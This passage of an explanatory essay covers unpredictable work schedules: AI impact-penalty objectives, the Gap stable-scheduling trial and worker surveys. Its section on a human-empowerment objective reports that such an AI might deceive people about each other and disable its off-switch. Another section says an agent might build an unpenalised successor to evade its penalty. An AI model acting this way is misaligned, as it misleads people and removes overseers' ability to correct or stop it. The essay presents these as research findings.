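The remedy is to imagine a reference agent that has followed the default course since the start. If it would need Nᵢ(s′) steps to reach goal i, the exponent in the formula becomes the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′). The real agent then gets no extra credit for reaching a goal sooner than the reference agent could, and no credit at all for a goal that would have become impossible anyway. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere, but only in deterministic worlds, which exclude a shop with unpredictable customers.

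In the experiments, agents without the reference took the sushi every time, and agents with it never did. An approximate version, which scales to larger problems, interfered 0.64 times per run without the reference and 0.05 times with it. The approximate version was less reliable at avoiding side effects. In the largest test, where a robot collects three coins from among three boxes, it caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for a robot with no penalty.

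### Counting other people's later value

These measures all track what the agent itself can do later. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what *others* can get instead. When the agent finishes in state s′, its final reward is

α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′).

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward. Each V is a guess at how well someone else will do from s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficient" α₂ serves as a penalty weight.

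Their main test is a workshop where two agents each have to build a box, using a factory that has only one key. In the version where both work at once, the second agent follows a fixed routine and the first learns what to do:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
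| Above 1 | Waits for the second agent to finish | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key but saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Once α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent gives up eight points to save the second agent eight.

Setting α₂ too high can also harm third parties. In another example, an agent can take a shortcut through someone's garden. It walks through if it places no weight on the owner and goes around if it places a modest weight on them. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route. A scheduler that put this much weight on keeping Ana's hours fixed might shift every fluctuation onto Ben.

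One variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), the value at the start. The agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent could still harm someone and do just enough good to offset the harm.

This approach comes closest to what Ana needs because the objective directly includes her losses. The paper doesn't explain how to obtain realistic value functions, and it notes that rewards for different people may be on very different scales.

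### Ana's evening class

Suppose Ana can book an evening class for $4. Attending is worth $10 to her, but she can't attend if she has to work. If the shop guarantees her the evening off, she books the class and gains $6. Now suppose the program tosses a coin to decide whether she works.

If it announces the result before she has to book, she books only when she is free. She gains $6 half the time and nothing the other half, so the evening is worth $3 to her on average. If it announces the result afterwards, she must pay $4 for an even chance of a $10 benefit, so booking is worth $1 on average. She still books, because not booking is worth nothing.

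A measure of reachability gives the two announcements the same score, even if it counts what Ana can reach instead of what the program can. The evening has four possible outcomes: she is free or working, with or without a booking. Whichever one she aims for by booking or not booking, she reaches it half the time under either announcement. But with late notice, she can no longer plan to attend if she is free *and* keep her $4 if she isn't. The measure does not capture this loss because the plan covers several outcomes, and no single outcome represents it.

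The future-task reward has the same limitation. Krakovna and colleagues expected single-state goals to be enough, because an agent can often split a more complex task into simple ones. For instance, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. But Ana's plan doesn't split up this way.

A measure of value can detect the difference only if it uses Ana's information. Suppose the program tosses the coin on Monday and stores the result, Ana has to book on Wednesday, and the program tells her the result on Friday. From Monday on, the result is part of the state. The usual way to compute a value function assumes that whoever is acting can see the state. On that assumption, the evening is worth $6 or $0 to Ana, or $3 on average, no matter when the program tells her, so the program incurs no penalty for keeping quiet. Only a calculation based on what she knows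 on Wednesday gives $1.

Late notice of the coin toss costs Ana $5 compared with a guaranteed free evening. The risk of having to work accounts for $3 of this, and the timing of the announcement for the other $2. A designer who wants the program to decide early needs an objective that includes the $2.

### An objective that rewards human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose making people's power to achieve their goals the AI's whole objective. The AI doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals that people might have, and builds up its objective in steps:

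1. For each possible goal g, C_g is the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay.
2. The person's power is I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, where ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.
3. The power of everyone present is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with one term per person.
4. A further formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures, giving extra weight to times and outcomes in which people have little power. The AI tends to choose actions that make this total larger.

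Because ζ is greater than 1, the measure favors reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The parameter ξ gives extra weight to the people with the least power. At ξ = 2, no improvement for three other people can make up for taking one person from 1 bit of power to none. An AI with this objective would be reluctant to give one worker all the late changes.

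A goal can be a *set* of outcomes, so the measure can represent Ana's plan to attend if she's free and save her money if she isn't. This makes a large difference with ζ = 2, the value that the paper favors, if we ignore discounting and count only how the evening ends:

| Ana's evening | Worth to Ana | Power, counting the four single outcomes | Power, with her plan added as a fifth goal |
|---|---|---|---|
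| Guaranteed free | $6 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Coin toss, early announcement | $3 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin toss, late announcement | $1 | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |

But the result depends heavily on the list of goals. The paper also offers a version that needs no chosen list because every state counts as a goal, including states along the way such as "has booked". By the same arithmetic, late notice gives Ana *more* power than early notice, 2 bits against about 1.3. The formula counts her ability to decide for certain whether to book, but it doesn't include her plan.

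#### Binding commitments

One theorem in the paper bears directly on predictability. Suppose an AI can bind itself in advance to any policy, and a single, perfectly rational person considers every action possible unless the AI has ruled it out. Then the AI does at least as well by binding itself, and usually better. Heitzig and Potham prove this by having the AI commit to exactly what it would have done anyway. Its behavior stays the same, but the person now predicts it correctly and can plan better, so she is at least as likely as before to achieve each of her goals.

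This is a good formal argument for an AI that people can anticipate, but it doesn't justify requiring two weeks' notice, because a policy is a rule for responding to circumstances. An AI could commit to the forecast rule behind Schedule C, and Ana would still learn her hours the night before. Any incentive to decide early has to come from the rest of the objective, including the part that favors reliable options, and the table shows that this incentive can instead favor deciding late.

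The objective also leaves out wages and sales, so a shop would not use it as its only objective. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could pursue another aim within a limit, such as never taking an action that lowers people's expected long-term power below its current level.

#### Incentives nobody wanted

One of several less welcome consequences the paper lists is that the AI might give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would leave them worse off. For example, a scheduler might falsely tell Ana that her colleagues have all agreed to swap shifts, and tell each of them that she has agreed, because everyone gains if everyone swaps. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between people's beliefs and the AI's model of how people behave, which would be another kind of predictability penalty.

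The AI might also resist being switched off. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves its pause button working if the chance that the person presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. It disables a button that would destroy it unless the chance of anyone pressing that button is negligible. The AI could also gain power faster than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these effects are bad, since each occurs only when it raises people's measured power. But that measurement depends heavily on the list of goals, so this offers little reassurance. They report no experiments, and call for others to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

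### Penalizing improvements

A penalty on every change also discourages good changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An impact penalty would push it to leave the carbon dioxide uncaptured. A penalty on the total mass of waste could favor a small amount of poison over a larger amount of oxygen. Similarly, a program penalized for every changed shift will be biased against a swap that Ana has asked for.

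Turner and colleagues had a reason to penalize gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can preserve its abilities by disabling the switch. Its abilities are then greater than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't apply. The decrease-only version failed the off-switch test for this reason.

That reason concerns the agent's own abilities and is much weaker when the measure is Ana's welfare. A scheduler can safely drop the penalty for changes she requests or freely accepts. To drop it for changes she hasn't asked for, the scheduler would have to predict whether she would welcome a free Saturday, for example, and she can judge that better than it can.

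### Finding a workable weight

λ must be high enough for the penalty to change the agent's behavior but low enough that the agent still acts. In the AUP experiments, the upper limit was exactly 1. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, and the penalty equaled Scale(s). The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

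Researchers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail. Armstrong and Levinstein observed earlier that the useful range of weights may be very small, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps might go straight from a useless agent to a dangerous one.

A scheduler is easier to tune in one respect, because even a very high λ leaves the shop staffed and only makes staffing more expensive. But for the same reason, the rule "high enough to be safe, low enough to work" isn't enough to set λ. The program picks Schedule B whether the charge on unpredictability is $10 an hour or $1,000, and the shop opens either way, so the choice of λ has to depend on what late notice costs Ana.

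A designer can also adjust the weight during use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise it after each bad outcome and lower it after each good one to hold the long-run rate of bad outcomes at a chosen target. A shop would then decide how many late changes are acceptable instead of what an hour of notice is worth, and managers and staff may find that question easier to discuss.

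### Do general impact measures help at all?

Naiff and Goel write that researchers hope "don't change much" will be easier to teach an AI than the full range of human values, but their review gives reasons for doubt. Suppose an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. A measure based on displaced mass would count this as a far greater impact than killing every human. To rule out such a measure, a designer has to specify which changes people care about, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

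They also note that even if a penalty stops an agent from gaining power for itself, the agent may still build a second agent that isn't subject to the penalty. Similarly, a scheduling program could leave every late change to a human manager, whose changes don't count against it.

Defenders can reply that a rough measure may still prevent the worst accidents. The gridworld results give this some support, since a penalty based on five random goals protected crates and people. But all those tests involved physical objects whose loss shows up in the state of the board, whereas Ana's loss from late notice depends on what she knew on Wednesday.

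For scheduling, the case for a general measure of impact is weak. Such a measure makes most sense when designers can't foresee the damage, and the damage from late notice is already familiar. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a designer who is worried about a particular vase can penalize breaking it. A direct penalty on unpredictability, measured from what Ana could have known when she had to plan, is simpler than any of these general penalties and wouldn't protect the program's own options.

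## The randomized trial of stable schedules at Gap

An employer's software needs a separate penalty on unpredictability only if unpredictable schedules make the employer money. They do in Ana's example, but it covers only wages and lost sales. A real shop may also lose money when its staff arrive late, quit or don't know where the stock is. Between November 2015 and August 2016, researchers changed schedules in some of 28 Gap clothing stores around San Francisco and Chicago to see whether more stability would hurt the company financially. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that more stability helped the company financially.

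### What the stores changed

Williams, Lambert and colleagues, in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, their 2018 report on the trial, describe the design. Three Bay Area stores helped to develop the practices and stayed in the treatment group. The researchers matched the other 25 by headcount and sales and then assigned them at random, which made 19 treated stores and 9 controls. Managers of treated stores agreed to try five practices:

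1. Employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and managers could post extra shifts there.
2. Shifts across the store started and ended at standard times.
3. Each employee worked the same days and times from week to week, as far as possible ("core scheduling").
4. A core group of part-timers got a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
5. Thirteen of the 19 stores got extra staff hours, paid for by Gap, at times when the researchers judged them understaffed.

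Gap's scheduling software kept producing schedules as before, and managers usually implemented the practices by overriding some or all of its output.

In October 2015 Gap told all its US stores to post schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. Control stores followed both rules too, so the trial did not test advance notice. Schedules in the control stores were already closer to Ana's schedule B than to C, and the treatment was meant to move people from B toward A.

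### How much steadier the schedules became

Employees' schedules were still quite uncertain even with two weeks' notice. In weeks without the five practices, 46% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes earlier or later than posted. The practices lowered this to 41%. Both figures include changes that employees made themselves. By the last months of the trial, the standard deviation of scheduled weekly hours was nearly 7 hours in control stores and just under 6 in treated ones. Start and end times became somewhat more regular, but the days of the week people worked barely did.

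These are small improvements on very unstable schedules. For the average employee, the standard deviation of weekly hours was 71% of the mean, compared with 40% for Ana under Schedule B or C. The practices cut that ratio by about 4% for an employee with average tenure and 6% for one with 50 months. Managers apparently stabilized experienced employees' hours first, which Kesavan called "the rational thing" to *The New York Times*, as quoted in RetailWire's *Research ties regular shift schedules to higher retail sales* (2018). Newer employees' hours did not become less stable as a result.

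The average employee did not gain hours, although the 77 part-timers with the soft guarantee went from 21 hours a week to 26. In the quarter when the practices were at their peak, people in treated stores worked about 90 minutes a week less than those in control stores, even though about half of the part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. At Ana's wage, that comes to $24 a week, roughly what Ganong and colleagues' estimates imply that all the volatility in her pay costs her. The 90-minute difference comes from a simple comparison of two groups in one quarter, so the practices may not have caused all of it.

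Overall turnover didn't change. Experienced employees left less often, though, and the average tenure of those who quit fell by 10.8 months.

### Two figures for sales

Kesavan and colleagues used an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers followed through. Sales rose by 3.3% and labor hours fell by 1.8%, so sales per labor hour rose by 5.1%.

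The 2018 report's better-known figure is a 7% rise in *median* sales. A few weak stores can pull down an average while barely moving a median. If two stores out of three gained 7% and the third lost 4%, for example, the median gain would be 7% and the average gain 3.3%. The report also gives a 5% rise in productivity, but this can't be combined with the 7%, since sales growing faster than sales per hour would mean that hours rose. The trial's 3.3% average is the better measure of the practices' effect across all the stores.

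Williams and colleagues estimated the extra revenue at $2.9 million over 35 weeks, against $31,200 spent on extra staffing. The $2.9 million is not profit, because Gap still had to pay for the clothes, and the $31,200 leaves out the time managers spent on the changes.

#### Why productivity might have risen

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* summarizes later work on how the schedules raised productivity. Employees in treated stores turned more visitors into buyers, sold them more expensive items, and arrived late less often. When one person is late, others may have to skip breaks or stay longer, and the company pays for the extra time. One manager said that with only two possible start times, employees could remember which bus to catch. Another said that someone who works every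 Tuesday knows which promotion signs go up on Tuesdays.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the overall effect. The researchers randomized a bundle of practices, not punctuality or effort, and the managers interviewed knew which group they were in.

#### A weaker result from the same stores

Peter Fugiel, whose classification of schedules appeared earlier, also worked on the trial. In his dissertation, *Risk Governance and Precarity in the Scheduling Process* (2021), he averaged the data by quarter because it takes several weeks of shifts to measure how consistent a schedule is. He found no significant effect on productivity or on any of his four measures of consistency. One method did show a gain of $7.56 in sales per labor hour, about 6%, two quarters after the practices began. But the gain disappeared when he left out the three pilot stores,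 which weren't randomly assigned, and the same method also showed a gain a year before the practices began.

Fugiel's results don't rule out a financial benefit from stable schedules. One of his estimates is a gain of $3.23 per labor hour with a standard error of $7.99, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $12 to a gain of about $19. The 2018 report's figure of $6.20 is well inside that range. Two treated stores also ignored most of the practices throughout the trial. Fugiel concludes that the treatment was too weak to give a clear answer, which seems right. Still, the 5.1% figure looks less secure because another member of the team analyzed the same stores in a reasonable way and found no clear effect.

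Another difficulty is that the trial tested five practices together, so some of the extra sales may have come from the free staff hours. A rough calculation suggests that most did not. At the stores' median wage of about $11, $31,200 buys about 2,800 hours. At the average of $125 in sales per hour, those hours would bring in $350,000, or an eighth of the estimated $2.9 million. The added hours may have brought in more than the average, because the researchers aimed them at understaffed periods. The trial can't separate the effects of the other four practices from one another.

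The managers were volunteers, although only two declined, and the rest agreed before they knew which group they would be in. All the stores belonged to one clothing chain, which also helped fund the research. The results could easily be different in a hospital or a warehouse.

### Swings that customers did not cause

Retailers usually blame unstable schedules on unpredictable customers. Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in the stores' weekly payroll hours, the same share as in an earlier study of another retailer. Managers traced much of the rest to headquarters:

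- **Shipments.** One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another manager could usually get an accurate count only two days ahead.
- **Promotions.** Headquarters moved sales and markdowns after managers had posted their rosters. One store changed its window display three times in a week.
- **Visits by executives.** One manager got four days' notice of a visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. Another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never happened.

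Headquarters was at most one of several causes of the other 70%, and nobody measured how much each contributed. Some of it came from employees who called in sick or asked for changes, and some presumably came from bad forecasts. The evidence against headquarters consists of interviews with store managers, who have their own reasons to blame it, and headquarters in turn blamed the stores.

Also, the 30% refers to a store's total hours, and one person's hours can vary much more. In a treated store with 21 part-timers, their average scheduled hours stayed fairly level while individuals' hours varied widely from week to week. Even with steady demand, Ana's hours could still change each week if the software kept dividing the same total differently among the staff.

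Where headquarters does cause the swings, it can make notice cheaper to provide. Suppose Ana's employer fixed its promotion and shipment dates earlier, so that the three-week forecast was right 90% of the time instead of 70%. Lost sales under Schedule B would fall from $96 a week to $32. The program would then choose B over C at any λ above $3.20 per hour of unpredictability, down from $9.60. Late notice costs Ana $60 a week, or $6 an hour, so setting λ equal to her cost would now be enough to get her three weeks' notice.

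A penalty inside the scheduling program can't achieve this, because the program takes the promotion dates as given. The penalty would have to fall on the department that moves the promotion.

### Costs that the software left out

Williams and colleagues describe how retailers typically build a schedule. The finance department takes sales or traffic figures from the same week last year, and an algorithm adjusts them for trends and weather. A second algorithm converts the forecast into labor hours. The software assigns those hours to full-timers first, then spreads the rest over part-timers based on their availability. No step accounts for what unstable hours cost the company.

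Unstable schedules hurt retailers in several ways besides lateness and lost sales. Turnover at another retailer may have cost as much as 20% of payroll. Managers spend hours fixing the schedules the software produces, and one said that steadier shifts had cut this work from three or four hours to an hour and a half. Short, uncertain hours also make employees less available. At Gap, 49% of part-timers had a second job, and some couldn't stay late when a manager asked because they were due at their other job.

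Better forecasting might not uncover these losses. If unstable schedules lower this year's sales, next year's forecast starts from the lower figure and the software assigns too few hours again. Sales then come in about as low as predicted, and the forecast looks accurate. Someone has to try a different kind of schedule, as the trial did, to find out that sales could be higher. Store managers suspected the problem, but some people at headquarters dismissed their complaints as "emotional scheduling", an idea software vendors promoted.

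### A wrong profit estimate or a missing human cost

An optimizer can therefore choose Schedule C because its profit estimate omits some of the shop's losses, or because its objective omits Ana's losses. A better profit estimate corrects only the first error.

Suppose late notice costs Ana's shop $50 a week in lateness and turnover, on top of the $60 it costs her:

| What the program counts | Schedule B | Schedule C | Choice |
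|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and lost sales | $496 | $400 | C |
| Also the shop's hidden losses | $496 | $450 | C |
| Also Ana's losses, but not the shop's hidden ones | $496 | $460 | C |
| All of these | $496 | $510 | B |

If the hidden losses were $100, the second row would favor B without a penalty, and the shop would give notice out of self-interest. If they were $50, the shop would still need a penalty to choose B, but λ would only have to exceed $4.60 instead of $9.60.

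If the 5.1% estimate is roughly right, Gap's software was making the first error, and the chain could have made schedules somewhat steadier at no cost. But that result applies only to the modest increase in stability that the stores achieved. Williams and colleagues expect a "sweet spot" beyond which more stability costs more than it earns, and they leave finding it to others.

An employer that chose the most profitable level of schedule stability would still provide too little once its workers' losses count. Profit is flat at its peak, so a slightly steadier schedule would cost the employer almost nothing. Unless workers have nothing more to gain from stability, some positive λ therefore improves the combined result, even if the employer's profit estimate is perfect.

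Some of those gains would not show up in sales records. The Center for WorkLife Law reports that the trial improved employees' sleep quality by 6 to 8%, and Evidence for Action's *Counting the Drawer, or Counting Sheep?* adds that it reduced stress among parents and people with a second job. Better sleep may help sales a little, but it mostly benefits the employees themselves.

Maximizing profit also affects who gets stability. Gap's managers gave the most stability to experienced employees, who are expensive to lose. A scheduling program that estimated profit very accurately would probably do the same, and a single father in his first month would have to wait for a stable schedule, however much a late change hurt him.

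Gap's later decisions are a reason not to rely on profit alone to keep schedules stable. Glossy reports that the chain announced a shift-management app for all its stores and a plan to match staffing more closely to expected traffic. The app gives employees some control, but closer matching could make their hours less steady. Gap also cut the notice period from two weeks to ten days when the study ended. The cut doesn't contradict the trial, which couldn't show whether the extra four days paid for themselves because control stores also gave two weeks' notice. Employees in San Francisco kept the two weeks because a city law required it.

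## Worker surveys and employer records

The Gap trial couldn't measure the harm from very late notice, because even its control stores posted schedules two weeks ahead. Many US workers get much less notice. Researchers have surveyed them about their sleep, mood and finances, and used employers' records to study who quits. This evidence covers far more people than the trial did, but almost none of them were assigned their schedules at random. Jobs with bad schedules may also be worse in other ways, and managers may give the worst schedules to people who are already struggling.

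### How common short notice is

Gallup estimates that 27% of US employees, across all kinds of jobs, lack two weeks' notice of their schedules. The share in service jobs is about twice as high. The Shift Project is an academic survey of hourly workers at large US companies. Its *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026) draws on answers from workers in food service, retail, logistics and hospitality between 2023 and 2025. Of these workers, 59% had less than two weeks' notice, 26% worked on call, 15% had a shift canceled and 63% had the timing of a shift changed.

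In the project's 2016–17 surveys of shop and restaurant workers, 16% had at most two days' notice of their schedules, 18% had three to six days, 30% had one to two weeks and 37% had more (Schneider and Harknett, 2018, *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*). In total, 64% had less than two weeks' notice. The later surveys cover more industries, so their lower figure of 59% doesn't show that notice has improved.

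On-call work varies more from place to place than advance notice does. The Shift Project's *Unpredictable and Unstable* reports that 59% of fast-food workers in Los Angeles have less than two weeks' notice, the same as in the national sample, but 40% work on-call shifts.

The National Women's Law Center's *Collateral Damage* (2025) reports that Black and Latinx workers are more likely than white workers to have under two weeks' notice of their schedules. In shops and restaurants, people of color, especially women, have more canceled and on-call shifts than white colleagues at the same company.

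### Recruiting workers through Facebook

There is no list of all hourly workers at large US chains, so researchers can't easily draw a random sample of them. Schneider and Harknett instead recruited through Facebook, which lets advertisers choose their audience by employer. They advertised a survey to adults under 65 who worked for one of 80 large retail and restaurant companies, and offered a chance to win an iPad. Facebook displayed the advertisements about 5 million times, and 60,409 people started the survey. The researchers analyzed responses from the 27,792 hourly workers who finished it.

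The researchers then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, so that the sample matched Census Bureau data on similar workers. Weighting can correct for having too few older men, for example, but not for any tendency of unhappy 25-year-olds to click more often than contented ones.

Schneider and Harknett looked for that kind of bias by running advertisements with contrasting messages, such as one about too few hours and one about overwork. If the sample depended heavily on who felt aggrieved, the relationship between schedules and wellbeing might differ between the groups each message attracted. They found no sign of an important difference.

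They also compared their sample with retail workers in a government survey that follows one generation of Americans. About half of each group had no control over their schedules. More of the Facebook sample had over a week's notice (64% against 57%), but their weekly hours also varied more (35% against 24%). The advertisements evidently didn't attract only people with terrible schedules. Still, the sample leaves out small employers, so it is weak evidence about a shop with five staff.

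### Distress, sleep and happiness

Schneider and Harknett asked workers how often in the past month they had felt sad, nervous, restless, hopeless or overwhelmed. About half reported more than a little distress. The researchers compared workers who had different schedules but were alike in age, race, education, wage, usual hours, time in the job and several other respects.

They also scored each schedule on an instability scale, with one point for each of six features:

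- hours that vary
- less than two weeks' notice
- a canceled shift
- on-call work
- a "clopening", which means closing the store and then opening it the next morning
- no input into the schedule

About 35% of workers with few of these features slept well, compared with 15% of those with five or more. *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) found a similar pattern among more than 16,000 workers. Those with unstable schedules also had more trouble falling asleep and staying asleep.

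To compare schedules with pay, Schneider and Harknett calculated what their models would predict if a worker's schedule or wage changed. The figures are in percentage points:

| Change | Distressed | Sleeps well | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0–2 days' notice to 3–6 days | −4.5 | +1.4 | +4.4 |
| From 0–2 days' notice to 1–2 weeks | −7.9 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| From 0–2 days' notice to over 2 weeks | −8.1 | +6.6 | +9.2 |
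| No more on-call shifts | −14.8 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| No more clopenings | −11.1 | +7.7 | +7.5 |
| Raise from $7.25 an hour to $11.25 | −2.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The study, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2019, concludes that schedules are more strongly related to wellbeing than wages are. The Shift Project's brief of the same title repeats this comparison.

That is a fair description of the correlations, but it would be a mistake to use them to put a dollar value on schedule changes. If a $4 raise lowers distress by 2 points, going from two days' notice to over two weeks would be worth a raise of about $16 an hour, which would double Ana's pay. Ending on-call shifts would be worth about $30 an hour.

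These prices are hard to believe, and the schedule estimates could be too large for at least two reasons. First, workers described their schedules and their moods in the same survey. Someone having a miserable month may be more likely to remember a canceled shift or to feel that she has no say over her schedule, but her mood probably has less effect on the hourly wage she reports. Second, managers may give unstable schedules to employees who are already doing badly.

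Schneider and Harknett knew who each person worked for, so they compared people at the same company, and the results held up. The tendency of unhappy people to end up at bad companies therefore can't explain the whole pattern. But the comparison doesn't account for managers who give their favorites the steady shifts within a store, and the researchers say they could not address this.

### Varying hours, short notice and lack of control

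Ana's Schedule C combines variable hours, less than a day's notice and no control. The survey measured all three, but Schneider and Harknett entered them into their models one at a time. Their estimates therefore don't isolate how much each contributes, because each estimate also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany that condition.

Variable hours had the weakest link to well-being. The survey's measure of variation is the gap between a worker's longest and shortest weeks divided by the longest, which is 57% for Ana under both B and C. In the models, a worker like her is about 5 points more likely to be distressed than one with constant hours, but the evidence for that difference is statistically weak. More variable hours were also associated with slightly worse sleep but had no clear relationship with happiness.

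The table shows an 8-point difference between two days' notice and more than two weeks' notice. Nearly all of that difference came within the first week or so of notice. Workers with one to two weeks' notice were no more distressed than those with longer notice, and the small differences in their sleep and happiness could easily be due to chance.

Lack of control had the strongest link to distress of the three, at roughly 13 points. The amount of control made no difference as long as workers had some say. Those whose employers set the schedule with their input were no more distressed than those who mostly chose their own hours.

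We can't add the three figures, because the same workers often have all three problems. If the ranking is roughly right, though, a penalty on variability would target the least harmful part of Schedule C. The results also suggest that an objective should penalize a cut in notice from seven days to one much more than a cut from fourteen to seven. They are also a reason not to use the instability scale itself as a penalty, because it gives one point each to ten days' notice, which had no link with distress, and to a canceled shift, which had a very strong one.

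#### Money or disrupted lives?

Unstable schedules could make people unhappy because they lose income or because they can't plan. Schneider and Harknett estimate that economic insecurity accounts for 42% of the link between schedule instability and distress, and conflict between work and family life for 76%. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

The second figure is probably too high. Three of the four questions about conflict mention the respondent's work schedule, and one is about whether it causes extra stress for her and her family. A worker whose schedule distresses her will naturally agree, so the question nearly measures distress twice. Still, a clear link with distress remained after the researchers accounted for economic insecurity. This fits the economic models' conclusion that notice is worth more for planning than for smoothing spending.

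### Going without food or housing

In *Hard Times*, Schneider and Harknett (2019) used the same kind of data to study material hardship, such as going hungry, putting off medical care or moving in with relatives for lack of money. They used a shorter scale, with one point each for less than two weeks' notice, on-call work, a canceled shift and a last-minute change in a shift's timing.

The 2021 version covers 37,263 workers at 127 companies. After adjusting for wages, income and hours, the predicted chance of any hardship rises from about half at the bottom of the scale to 70–75% at the top, according to *How steeply does hardship rise with schedule unpredictability?*, a page by the scheduling-software vendor Soon. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *The Connection Between Unpredictable Work Schedules and Meeting Basic Household Needs* (2021) reports that nearly a quarter of workers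 with none of the four problems experienced hunger hardship, and that workers with all four were twice as likely to experience it.

Canceled shifts had the strongest link with hardship. In the earlier version of the study, 42% of workers with a recent cancellation reported hunger hardship, compared with 29% of other workers. This makes sense because a canceled five-hour shift costs Ana $80 in wages, while moving a shift from morning to evening may cost her nothing.

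The order of events is a serious problem because workers reported hardship over the past year but schedules over the past month. Someone who ran out of food in January may have taken a job with a bad schedule in June because she was desperate. Schneider and Harknett tried looking only at people who had been in their jobs for at least a year. That excludes recent hires, but a manager could still have changed a worker's schedule after her hardship began.

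They also interviewed some workers three times, in spring 2017, fall 2017 and spring 2018, and related hardship in the last interview to schedules in the second. This is better than a single survey, but it doesn't establish whether the schedules or the hardship came first, because the last interview asked about the previous 12 months, and about half of that period came before the second interview. Only 1,000 of the original 4,311 workers completed all three interviews.

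### Who quits

Resignations are easier to date. In *Uncertain Time* (2019), Choper, Schneider and Harknett followed Shift Project workers to see whether unstable schedules led them to quit. Soon's *Do Unstable Schedules Make Employees Quit?* summarizes the published version, which covers 1,827 workers. Instability strongly predicted actual departures among the roughly one-third of workers with relatively unstable schedules. Lower job satisfaction accounted for just under half of this link, and work-family conflict for another quarter.

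The pattern extends beyond big chains. Equitable Growth's *New research shows unstable schedules do not offer more flexibility* reports that, among Americans born between 1980 and 1984, scheduling risk reduced the chance of staying with an employer for two years by 10 percentage points.

In both studies, the schedule came before the departure. But a manager who expects someone to leave may stop giving her good shifts, and a worker who is about to leave may start turning shifts down. Either would make the worker's schedule less stable because she was going to quit.

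Bergman, David and Song, who studied salaried nurses in home healthcare, found a way around this. Their method, known as instrumental variables, works roughly as follows:

1. When a nurse takes time off, her colleagues have to cover her visits, so their schedules become more volatile.
2. The timing of her absence has nothing to do with whether a particular colleague was already planning to quit.
3. So if colleagues quit more often after such absences, volatility is probably the cause.

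*I Quit* (2023), the published version of their study, measures volatility from time-stamped work logs, so it doesn't depend on workers' memory or mood. Basiouny (2023) reports its result as a 20% increase in a worker's chance of quitting after 30 days of high shift variability in a year.

This is the strongest evidence here that unstable schedules cause people to leave, but it assumes that absences affect whether colleagues quit only by making their schedules less stable. Absences might also give colleagues more work, and a nurse could quit because she is exhausted. Or several nurses may take time off because the office is badly run, which would also make their colleagues want to leave.

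The nurses were on salary, so lost pay probably doesn't explain the result, which makes the study a useful complement to the surveys of hourly workers. But a log of hours worked doesn't record when a nurse learned of each change, so the study can't show whether three weeks' warning, the difference between Schedules B and C, would have kept her in the job.

Employers also have reason to care about predictable schedules. Bergman says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to avoid burnout for shift workers* that large companies estimate how changes in pay and benefits will affect turnover but never do the same for volatile schedules. They may also overlook lost productivity. Bergman and colleagues cite *Call to Duty*, a study by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou of just-in-time scheduling in a restaurant chain, as linking unpredictable schedules to lower productivity.

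But an employer couldn't just copy the nurses' figure into its own software. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analyzed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that the best predictors of turnover differed from site to site. The best predictor might be short rests between shifts at one store, and uneven notice or refused requests for time off at another. These factors predict turnover but may not cause it. If refused requests predict resignations at a store, for example, the manager may be refusing people she already wants to lose.

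### Worse shifts than a colleague's

A worker may also care how her schedule compares with her colleagues'. *Workers with worse shifts than their colleagues were more likely to leave* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a July 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Paige Tsai, Ryan Buell and Chiara Farronato. They used records of about 167,000 shifts worked by 1,189 employees at nine restaurants in one group.

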